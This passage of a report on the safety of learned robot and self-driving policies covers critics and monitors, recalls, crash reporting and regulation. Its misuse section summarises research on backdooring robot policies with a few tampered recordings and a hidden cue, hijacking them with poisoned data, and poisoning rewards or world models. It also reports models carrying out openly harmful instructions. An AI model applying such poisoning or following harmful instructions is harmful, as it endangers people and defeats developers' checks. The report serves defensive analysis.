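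The same could happen with a real reward model. In the wrong-drawer experiment, a monitor that used Robometer's scores would have approved many of the failures that training on Robometer had made more common. The policy's distance from the original would not have revealed the problem either. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on Robometer moved about as far from the original as policies trained on rewards that didn't increase these failures.

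Before relying on a critic, developers can test whether it distinguishes failure from success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compares the values a model gives to successful and failing action sequences that start from the same situation. It calls a model "failure-insensitive" if the values are similar, even when both are low. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), critics fine-tuned only on successes were 26% less accurate at telling successes from failures.

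A monitor with its own failure data and a different kind of input protects better than a second critic trained on the same recordings. For the drawer arm, a force sensor would register a 30-newton pull regardless of the value the critic assigned to that pull.

### Steering away from trouble and trying again

Some systems use a critic or an anomaly score to correct the robot without calling for human help. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first trains an anomaly detector on the policy's demonstrations, then trains five critics on a reward that combines task success with a penalty for entering unfamiliar states. The critics can therefore give a lower value to an action that is likely to lead to an unfamiliar state, before the robot reaches that state.

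The original policy stays frozen. While it turns noise into an action, GUARD adjusts each step:

$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \tfrac{1}{K}\left[v_\theta\left(s, x^k, \tfrac{k}{K}\right) + \lambda\,\nabla_{\hat a} L(s,\hat a)\right].$$

Here $\hat a$ is an estimate of the finished action, and $L$ is the average of the critics' values minus half their standard deviation. The correction pushes the action towards higher values, but subtracting the standard deviation penalizes actions on which the critics disagree. The constant $\lambda$ sets the correction's strength.

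On four simulated tasks with a robot hand, GUARD raised average success from 60% to 96%. With random disturbances added to the movements, success rose from 41% to 80%. Using critics trained on task success alone raised success to only 66% without disturbances and 50% with them, so the anomaly signal accounted for much of the gain. Gupta and colleagues then tested GUARD, without further training, on a physical hand that handled a screwdriver. Each entry in the table is based on 20 trials.

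| Task | Success, original → GUARD | Drops, original → GUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rotating the screwdriver | 20% → 60% | 80% → 25% |
| Turn it upright, palm down | 70% → 95% | 30% → 5% |
| Turn it upright, palm up | 30% → 10% | 5% → 20% |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the palm-up result to the real screwdriver often rotating partway through the movement. This rarely happened in simulation, so the critics had little chance to learn how to correct it. The fall from six successes to two could be due to chance, but the explanation fits the wider problem that a critic can't predict a failure missing from its training data.

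GUARD's critics also detected failures better than the other methods' steering signals on a simulated door task, which shows that a critic can both guide a policy and detect its failures. However, GUARD kept training its critics on the steered policy's attempts, which could correct overestimates of an action's value that would remain in a critic left unchanged after training.

Failure-Aware Retry (*FAR*), described earlier, updates the policy only after an attempt fails. In one example, the gripper pushed a can away on the first attempt. FAR identified the moment of contact, and the robot grasped the can on its second attempt.

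On a second set of simulated tasks, the original policy succeeded 52% of the time with one attempt and 65% with plain retries, while FAR succeeded 71% of the time. On three real tasks, Hao and colleagues report an average gain of 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt, or about seven more successes in 60 runs. Some of that gain would come from retrying alone.

The update can also lower the success rate. Training the policy only to avoid the failed movements, without showing it better ones, gave an average success rate of 61% across six simulated settings, compared with 68% for plain retries. FAR has no failure detector and relies on the environment or a time limit to end an attempt. The random changes it makes to the next attempt also need limits, and Hao and colleagues list safer exploration as future work. Retrying is suitable after a missed grasp, but it can't undo harm such as a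 scald or a spill.

### What people can do when they take over

When automatic recovery fails or would be too risky, the system has to hand control to a person. What that person can do depends largely on where they are. These are typical arrangements:

| Person | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Robot teleoperator | The robot itself or its camera images, often with little sense of contact force | Move the arm, open the gripper, press an emergency stop |
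| Safety driver in the car | The road, the mirrors and the car's movement | Brake or steer immediately |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and a map, after a network delay | Answer a question or suggest a path; in some systems, drive the car |

A human supervisor may be present but not paying attention. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the US National Transportation Safety Board found that its safety driver had been looking at a phone. Even people who are watching may step in too late, as with the stalled tasks and the fast laundry-folding robot described earlier.

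Each alarm also takes up an operator's time. If one operator supervises 20 robots that each make 30 attempts an hour, a 5% false-alarm rate produces up to 30 false alarms an hour. Spending two minutes on each of 30 false alarms would fill the hour and leave no time for real failures.

Remote help adds further delays. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A safety driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops it in 25 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time and a network delay of 0.2 seconds needs 27 metres. If the remote driver first needs ten seconds to understand the scene, the car travels another 100 metres. The car itself must therefore handle any danger only seconds away, and remote help is better suited to a car that has already stopped safely.

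Even then, remote driving can cause a collision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash report that Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston, and a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026. At 2 mph, a car travels less than a metre during a one-second delay, so a poor view or a misjudgement may explain the Houston crash better than a slow connection. Walford does not say how often operators take over, so these three incidents don't establish how risky remote driving is.

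### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping, the simplest response to an alarm, can create a new hazard or leave one in place. If a robot freezes while pouring tea, the tea keeps flowing. If its gripper has closed on someone's finger, the robot needs to open the gripper, because freezing keeps the finger trapped. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that drives slowly off it.

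Stopped cars can also endanger people elsewhere. Walford reports that a power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars, and that gridlock in San Francisco on July 4, 2026 required towing. NHTSA's administrator has told developers of self-driving cars to keep their vehicles from interfering with emergency services, after such vehicles repeatedly entered emergency scenes or obstructed responders.

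When many cars need help for the same reason, they can also overwhelm the remote assistants. If 1,600 cars call 40 assistants at once and each call takes three minutes, the last car waits about two hours. An operator can't plan for such an event from the average number of calls per day.

Developers therefore need a different response for each stage of a task. A robot carrying a hot pan could set it down on the nearest clear surface, while a car could leave the traffic lane before it stops. Because these responses are also movements, they need their own tests, including some run without the camera, network or policy that triggered the alarm.

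## Release decisions, incident reporting and regulation

Once a developer has test results, limits on unsafe actions and a planned response to each kind of alarm, someone has to decide whether the policy is fit for homes or public roads. Driving software changes every few weeks, so the developer has to decide again with each update.

### The safety case

Many developers base the release decision on a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Part of the safety case for the car that has to pass a parked van might look like this:

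| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows enough to stop for a person hidden by the van | Closed-loop simulation, staged tests with a dummy | People step out later or faster on real roads than in the tests |
| Reinforcement learning did not make passes faster or closer | Speeds and gaps before and after training | The score that trained the planner also judged the test |
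| A separate speed limit stops a bad plan | Tests with deliberately dangerous plans | The sensors miss the van |
| The company will notice if real driving is worse than predicted | Near misses compared with a forecast | Nobody has decided what number would stop the release |

Developers usually write their own safety cases, and people who already believe a product is safe tend to collect evidence that supports their belief. After a fire on a British Nimrod military aircraft killed 14 people in 2006, the official inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe. An independent reviewer who can refuse a release offers some protection, but only if they can examine the reward, the labels and the failed runs.

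Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, publishes more than most companies about how it approves software releases. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), its engineers treat each approval as a judgement about the risk that remains in a new software version. They give criteria for that judgement but not Waymo's numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether a particular release met the thresholds.

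### Staged release and stopping rules

A developer can limit the reach of an undetected fault by installing an update on a few vehicles first. The developer also needs to set a rule beforehand for when to stop the rollout.

Suppose a fleet's current software has one serious near miss per 100,000 miles. The first stage of an update covers 500,000 miles, so the developer expects five near misses and decides to halt the rollout if there are nine. If the update has the same rate as the old software, there is a 7% chance of halting it by mistake. If it doubles the rate, there is a 33% chance that it passes. If the stage instead covers two million miles and the developer halts at 28 near misses, the chance that an update with double the rate passes falls to about 2%, and the chance of a mistaken halt falls to 5%.

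Rare faults are harder to catch. A fault that occurs on average once per million miles has only a 39% chance of appearing at least once in the 500,000-mile stage. The sensible limit for a severe event, such as driving at a child, is one occurrence.

Stopping can also mean restricting where or when the vehicles drive while engineers work on a fix. Waymo did this in June 2026, when it recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep driving at speed. The recall acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, records that Waymo changed the scope of its operations before a remedy was ready. A month earlier, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described an interim remedy for cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

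### What companies disclose about training

Public documents confirm that several driving companies use generative models and reinforcement learning, but few give the reward.

In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes one large model that underlies three systems. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator creates scenes, and the Critic looks for poor driving. Waymo uses the Simulator and the Critic to improve the Driver by reinforcement learning. The Critic also flags poor driving on real roads, and Waymo uses it to check whether retraining fixed the problem. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path.

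Waymo doesn't say whether its Critic computes a value function, what it rewards, or how people audit it. A Critic used both to find a problem and to confirm the repair could miss the same kind of error both times, although Waymo also requires a wider safety review before release. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 Waymo paper, describes a reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation cut failures in the hardest simulated scenes by over 38%. The paper doesn't establish that Waymo's robotaxis use that reward.

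NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that writes out its reasoning and then generates a path by diffusion. The reward combines the quality of the reasoning, its agreement with the path, and the quality of the path. A large reasoning model scores the quality of the reasoning. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45%, but a large reasoning model was also used to measure that improvement, so the figure is weaker evidence than the paper's driving results. NVIDIA has released a version of the model, so outsiders can run their own tests.

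The British company Wayve disclosed a complete reward function in its 2018 paper *Learning to Drive in a Day*. A small car learned to follow a lane on a private road. It was rewarded for forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over. The value function therefore estimated how far the car would get before an intervention. If the safety driver had tolerated close calls, the value function would have assigned them high values. Wayve has since published a great deal about GAIA, its generative models of driving video, but much less about the rewards used for its current products.

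Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told a computer-vision conference in October 2025 that a single neural network turns camera images into driving commands. He also described a learned simulator for testing new versions and for reinforcement learning, but Tesla has not published the reward used in that learning.

Robot makers are more open about rewards, at least in research. Physical Intelligence published RECAP's reward formula and labelling rules, and Skild AI published the terms of FlowDPG's reward and the effect of removing them. Neither paper sets a standard for release into a home. Google DeepMind tests whether its Gemini Robotics models recognise dangerous situations and instructions, and says developers can connect the models to separate low-level safety controllers.

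### An update that made cars pass school buses

In most US states, drivers must wait behind a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could then determine that the car was in the bus's way and move it.

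| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, found by Waymo's field monitoring |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

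Eight weeks passed between the first known case of the fault and the end of the rollout. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) puts the mileage of Waymo's fleet at roughly two million miles a week, so the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

The feature that moved the car had not changed, but new predictions from another part of the software made it dangerous, so a test of prediction accuracy alone could have missed the problem. A release review has to test the whole car in situations where several rules compete, even when engineers have changed only one component.

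Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had reported updating the software. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving while pupils were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to. Education Week (2026) reported that the district repeated its request in January 2026, when its count of incidents had reached 23.

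On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened before March or led to no citation. Neither statement includes the number of school buses the cars encountered, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

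The later incidents may also have different causes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that in one Austin case, a car stopped behind a bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan and then passed the bus. Retraining the driving model would not necessarily prevent such a case. NHTSA is still looking for the causes, and Waymo's recall report doesn't mention a reward or a value function.

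### Lane changes into other cars

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened investigation PE26003 into Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Every car had an operator in the driver's seat, and one minor injury was alleged. Investigators watched video of each crash. The cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane.

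NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". A reward that favours progress too strongly, a wrong prediction of another driver's speed, a sensor error or a hand-written rule could each produce the same lane change, and NHTSA doesn't distinguish between these causes in its document.

Recall 26E-059 followed in August and covered 223 vehicles. Avride says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its software could make inaccurate sideways movements "with high confidence", sometimes too suddenly for the operator to react. The report doesn't define that confidence or connect it to any training method. Avride's remedy restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software detected a possible conflict. A later update also warns the operator.

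The last of the three updates in the main fix reached every car on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. Avride did not conclude that the old behaviour called for a recall until 13 August, after NHTSA had asked for information and the company had reviewed the crashes, near misses and operator takeovers. The investigation therefore led to a public explanation of a fault that Avride says it had already fixed.

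That explanation is incomplete. The recall addresses sideways movements, but NHTSA also described cars that failed to slow for traffic ahead or struck stationary objects. In its report, Avride says NHTSA cited 21 incidents and doesn't explain why this differs from 16. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that the company has also said its incidents have become less frequent relative to mileage, but the crash reports don't include the mileage needed to check this.

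### What crash reports contain and leave out

These investigations depend heavily on Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. Companies must report a crash only if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules.

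| Deadline | Crashes a company must report |
|---|---|
| Five days after learning of the crash | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck; for automated driving systems, also a vehicle towed away |
| 15th of the following month, automated driving systems only | Other crashes with property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something |

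NHTSA expects its reporting order to produce about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on Level 2 systems. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism and rejects using it to compare companies. In May 2026 it declined requests to add fleet mileage, near misses and independent verification to the requirements, mainly because of the extra work, though it can ask for more information in an investigation. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

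If a planner has learned to pass parked vans too fast, near misses would reveal the fault long before a collision did, but the order does not require the company to report them. The standard reports also leave out training rewards and value estimates.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its intended operating conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to withhold the narrative of a crash on a public road.

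The narrative in a crash report can at least show outsiders which manoeuvre to ask about. In April 2026, an Avride car moved from the left lane to the middle lane to avoid a parked work truck and was then involved in a collision, according to a copy of the company's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

Tesla withheld all three fields for two deaths in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Tesla cars had stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona with a driver-assistance system engaged, and that other vehicles hit them. The public can learn that the cars were stationary, but not why Tesla says they stopped. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in similarly redacted records. "Engaged" means only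 that the system was on, not that it caused the crash.

NHTSA can require information that the public never sees. It is investigating 58 incidents in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system broke traffic laws, including by driving in the wrong direction. NHTSA estimates that 2.9 million vehicles have the system. PDMS, the driving score discussed earlier, does not account for wrong-way driving, but no public record suggests that Tesla trains on that score. In March 2026, NHTSA opened a more advanced investigation, called an engineering analysis, into whether FSD detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026).

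Public source code is little help in investigating a crash if the device in the car was running different software. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance program, after five crashes killed three people and injured 11. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, found four of the five cited reports in NHTSA's public data. For one fatal crash, comma.ai reported that the device appeared to have been running third-party software.

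Some crashes may never reach the database, because companies have to report only the crashes they learn about. Consumer Reports notes that Ford found out about a fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents but can't regulate, wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record warnings and system faults.

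Public records seldom show whether a value function or a reward label caused a crash. Investigators would need the exact policy, the sensor data, the training rewards and a way to replay the scene with a corrected version of the policy to establish this. The lack of an explanation is not evidence that the value function worked well.

### Fleet statistics in favour of automated driving

Individual failures don't show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers. The best published comparison comes from Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) includes Waymo's statement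 that it has twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, which restates the 92% figure.

The researchers took human crash rates from police records and mileage estimates. They adjusted for unreported injuries and for Waymo driving more on some streets than others. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault. Errors in these adjustments would change the estimated benefit, but they would have to be very large to cancel a 92% difference.

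Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, counting liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and injury claims 92% lower. Waymo staff took part in both studies, but the second relies less on Waymo's own crash reports because it uses insurance claims.

These results are strong evidence about injuries for the roads and software the studies covered. Evidence about deaths requires far more driving, and 56.7 million miles is about a fifth of the 275 million death-free miles calculated earlier. An average can also improve while one behaviour gets worse. Driving past school buses added no injuries to Waymo's total, but it exposed children to a risk that a safety case should treat separately.

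Tesla has also told the public that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June letter citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. A human supervises FSD, so even a fair comparison would measure the driver and the software together.

### Rules for automated driving in December 2026

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears. The agency plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with objective tests, before the end of the current presidential term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such tests would measure driving behavior and would not have to examine how the driving policy was trained.

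On 24 June 2026, the United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and accept each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the US, and takes effect only through each country's own rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

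Under both regulations, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, present a safety case and monitor its vehicles after release. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not rely on learning that modifies itself in real time, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The regulations rely more on the manufacturer's processes and evidence than on fixed performance figures. This suits systems that differ widely in design, but the result then depends on how closely the authority examines the evidence.

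According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, the UN work treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation, assessment and a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. The robot fleet described earlier received new policies within minutes, but a car fleet would need a full review of each one first.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), most recently consolidated in March 2026, sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules combine an audit, tests, checks on the credibility of simulators and reporting after release. An approved system's safety review isn't always public. Popa reports that the Dutch authority approved Tesla's supervised FSD in April 2026, under a separate UN regulation for driver assistance, and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

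The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives, and the Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot services before then.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, China told the UN forum that its national regulation builds on the draft global text with more detailed provisions. Chinese carmakers must file over-the-air updates with regulators and get approval for those that affect automated driving functions, which gives the authorities a chance to examine a retrained policy before it reaches the road.

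### Standards for learned components

Three standards help developers of road vehicles turn these general duties into engineering work. UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for instance because a camera can't see through fog or a designer overlooked a situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles.

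| Standard | Training data | Rewards and value estimates | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The safety case must justify the data | Covered by the general argument for safety | The developer must keep the safety case current |
| ISO 21448 | Guidance on machine learning and gaps in coverage | A missing reward term can count as an inadequate specification | Monitoring in use can reopen the analysis |
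| ISO/PAS 8800 | Detailed process for specifying, checking and maintaining datasets | Covered by requirements for design and training | Monitoring and renewed assurance after changes |

All three standards cover training data and updates fairly directly. They cover rewards mostly by interpretation, and none provides a test for whether a reward is right. Under ISO 21448, an assessor could call a driving score's omission of direction an inadequate specification, but would first have to ask for the score's formula. The checks described earlier, such as scoring wrong-object failures before training, would fit into any of these processes if developers chose to include them.

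### Rules for robots

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned system that decides when to stop a robot near a person could fall into this group, but a learned policy that opens drawers probably would not if a conventional force limit protects people. The manufacturer's risk assessment still has to cover the whole machine.

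The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes after sale. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and must keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. Anyone who changes a machine's software in a way its manufacturer did not foresee can become subject to the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. This could apply to a company that adds noise steering to another company's robot.

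ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and their installations. It sets requirements for stopping, speed, separation from people and contact force, regardless of which program controls the movement. It has no method for auditing demonstrations, rewards or critics. For a factory version of the drawer arm, an installer would have to show that the force limit works even when the policy commands a harder pull. The standard doesn't cover a robot in someone's kitchen, where there may be no fence, no trained operator and nobody responsible for reporting near misses.

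## Deliberate misuse and proposals to prevent it

Standards and safety cases are meant for developers who want their robots to be safe, but the training methods work equally well for someone who doesn't. Training makes an action more common when its value $Q$ is high, whether the robot is rewarded for folding shirts or for injuring people.

For the car behind the parked van, squeezing past had a correct value of −5, so the formula for the best policy made it extremely rare. If someone chose a reward that made the value +5, the same formula and recordings would give, at $\beta = 2$, a policy that squeezes past 97% of the time. Careful checks can reveal an accidental label error because the reward then differs from what the developer wanted. There is no such difference when someone sets a harmful reward on purpose, since the critic is accurate and the policy does what its trainer intended.

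This formula can't amplify a movement that the starting policy never makes, so a person with a harmful aim still needs suitable recordings, or a robot or simulator to practise on. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment on one A100, a data-centre processor, for 24 to 72 hours. Their tasks were small and simulated, though, and a real robot would need more data and trials.

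### An owner who trains for harm

An owner who wants to retrain a robot to do harm needs one that accepts new software, a policy to start from and a way to assign rewards. Most vision-language-action models have not been trained to refuse harmful instructions, so the owner has no such training to remove. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models in simulated household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm, and reports that the training data for these models contain no refusals.

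They also fine-tuned three of the models on demonstrations without any hazards. The share of hazardous runs that ended in harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5, from 2.0% to 13.8% for π0 and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA. A run counted as harmful if the simulated objects reached a dangerous arrangement, but the simulator doesn't model burns or injuries. The fine-tuning wasn't intended to cause harm, so these results are only indirect evidence about misuse by a malicious owner. They suggest that lack of skill is the main barrier to harm at present, since even the fine-tuned models failed in at least 65% of these runs.

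In *The case for physical AI safety*, the founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute, a new research organisation, list malicious developers among the risks. They also worry that owners who run a model on their own computers could remove its guardrails by fine-tuning it. They describe these dangers as plausible but don't measure them. An owner could also misuse a robot in simpler ways, such as steering it by remote control. Training a model for misuse would matter most to someone who wanted many robots to act without operators.

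### An outsider who tampers with shared data or models

An outsider without a robot can sabotage a policy by contributing recordings, labels or models that other people will use. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, tested this on a real low-cost arm that moves a toy brick, adding three tampered recordings to 320 clean ones. The resulting policy failed in every trial that contained a hidden cue. Without the cue, it succeeded about half the time, as an untampered policy did.

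A single tampered recording cut the policy's success rate to 6.7% when the cue was present. The tampering caused only part of that drop, because the cue also lowered the untampered policy's success rate, to about 28%. The study covers one robot and one task, and the tampering only disabled the arm. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether so few tampered recordings would be enough in a community collection of about 22,900.

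Redirecting a robot to another task may be more dangerous than disabling it. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that, with 1% of the training data altered, a simulated robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of trials. It still completed 95.2% of its normal tasks, so an ordinary success test would have shown little sign of the attack.

Training with rewards adds other targets. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) works out mathematically when altered rewards can make a learner adopt an attacker's policy and when they can't. It measures the attacker's effort as the total change to the rewards,

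$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|r_{h,t} - \hat r_{h,t}\right|,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ the altered one, $T$ the number of attempts and $H$ the number of steps in each. The theory assumes a simplified kind of task and an attacker who can intercept every reward, so its results don't transfer directly to a robot company's data.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) considers a less powerful attacker, a data supplier who can't change the rewards or the instructions. The supplier's recordings look safe but corrupt a world model, so later training inside that model can reward dangerous behaviour. The supplier needs full access to the world model's internal calculations, which is easy to get if the model is public. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) examines tampering with driving agents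 trained by offline reinforcement learning.

A corrupted reward model could affect every developer who downloads it. The wrong-drawer fault was accidental, but it came from a published reward model and so gives some idea of how widely deliberate corruption could spread.

### A user who gives a harmful instruction

Anyone permitted to give a finished robot instructions can misdirect it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) found that π0.5 completed 95% to 97% of its tasks in a simulated kitchen, whether the stated purpose was harmful or harmless. Chang and colleagues tested eight models, seven of which never declined a hazardous task. The eighth stayed still in 4.4% of hazardous runs, but it also completed none of the safe tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) notes that developers train such models mainly to predict actions or imitate movements.

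General-purpose vision-language models can also control a robot by choosing from a list of motion commands, and they can refuse in words. Chang and colleagues tested twelve such models. When asked, ten of them identified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused more than 70% of the time when controlling the robot.

The scenes closest to deliberate misuse are those in which the plain instruction openly states the harm.

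| Model controlling the robot | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.7% | 29.6% |
| All twelve models | 37.4% | 25.2% |

In the remaining runs, the robot failed for other reasons. The researchers used reworded instructions for these results, but rewording changed the harm rate little across all the scenes. So the best models refuse most openly harmful requests, while the action models almost never refuse them.

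### Open release of weights, reward models and code

A malicious owner who uses public weights doesn't have to pay to train a capable model, and the publisher can't withdraw the weights after releasing them. The world-model study shows that public weights also help some tamperers. The founders of the Physical AI Safety Institute are concerned about models that run locally, where no company can monitor how people use them.

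Public release also lets outsiders find faults. Karne and Balaji ran their tests on public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Outside researchers were able to find and repair the wrong-drawer fault because the developers had published the reward model. A private reward model could have the same fault, and outsiders could not check for it.

Robot hardware is a precedent for both the benefits and the risks of publishing research. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations that the US military had funded. According to El Español's *La china Unitree aprovecha un proyecto militar de EEUU* (2026), the Pentagon had made the research public, and China already holds military exercises with armed robots of this kind. Publishing the research led to cheaper walking robots,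 but the Pentagon could not control who armed them.

Open weights make little difference to someone using a finished robot, but they may matter a great deal to an owner who wants to retrain one. The case for releasing reward models seems stronger than for releasing the most capable policies, because a hidden fault in one reward model can mislead many honest developers. But a general reward model can also score how well a robot follows a harmful instruction. Current policies perform poorly on harmful tasks, which is a reason to accept their release for now, but that reason will weaken as the policies improve.

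### Checking where data and models came from

A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether the file has changed since its publisher released it. A signed record can show who supplied each recording, but neither method proves that the original data was free of malicious content.

Inspecting a sample of the recordings gives weak protection when only a few are bad. Suppose 3 of 323 recordings are tampered with, and an inspector would recognise any of them on sight. Checking 50 at random finds at least one with a probability of

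$$1 - \frac{273\cdot 272\cdot 271}{323\cdot 322\cdot 321} \approx 40\%.$$

The inspector would have to check 204 to reach 95%. Recordings that look safe, like those in the world-model study, would pass even if the inspector checked every one.

Testing the finished policy can also miss hidden behaviour, because even 3,000 successful runs provide no evidence about how the policy responds to a cue that none of them contained. Retraining on clean data helps more because it usually erases the hidden behaviour, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) shows that an attacker can make it persist. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer suppliers they can identify and to keep a private set of human-labelled attempts for testing any reward model they download. Bühler and Schutera argue that open robotics projects should treat the origin of data as a primary concern.

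### Refusals, force limits and logs

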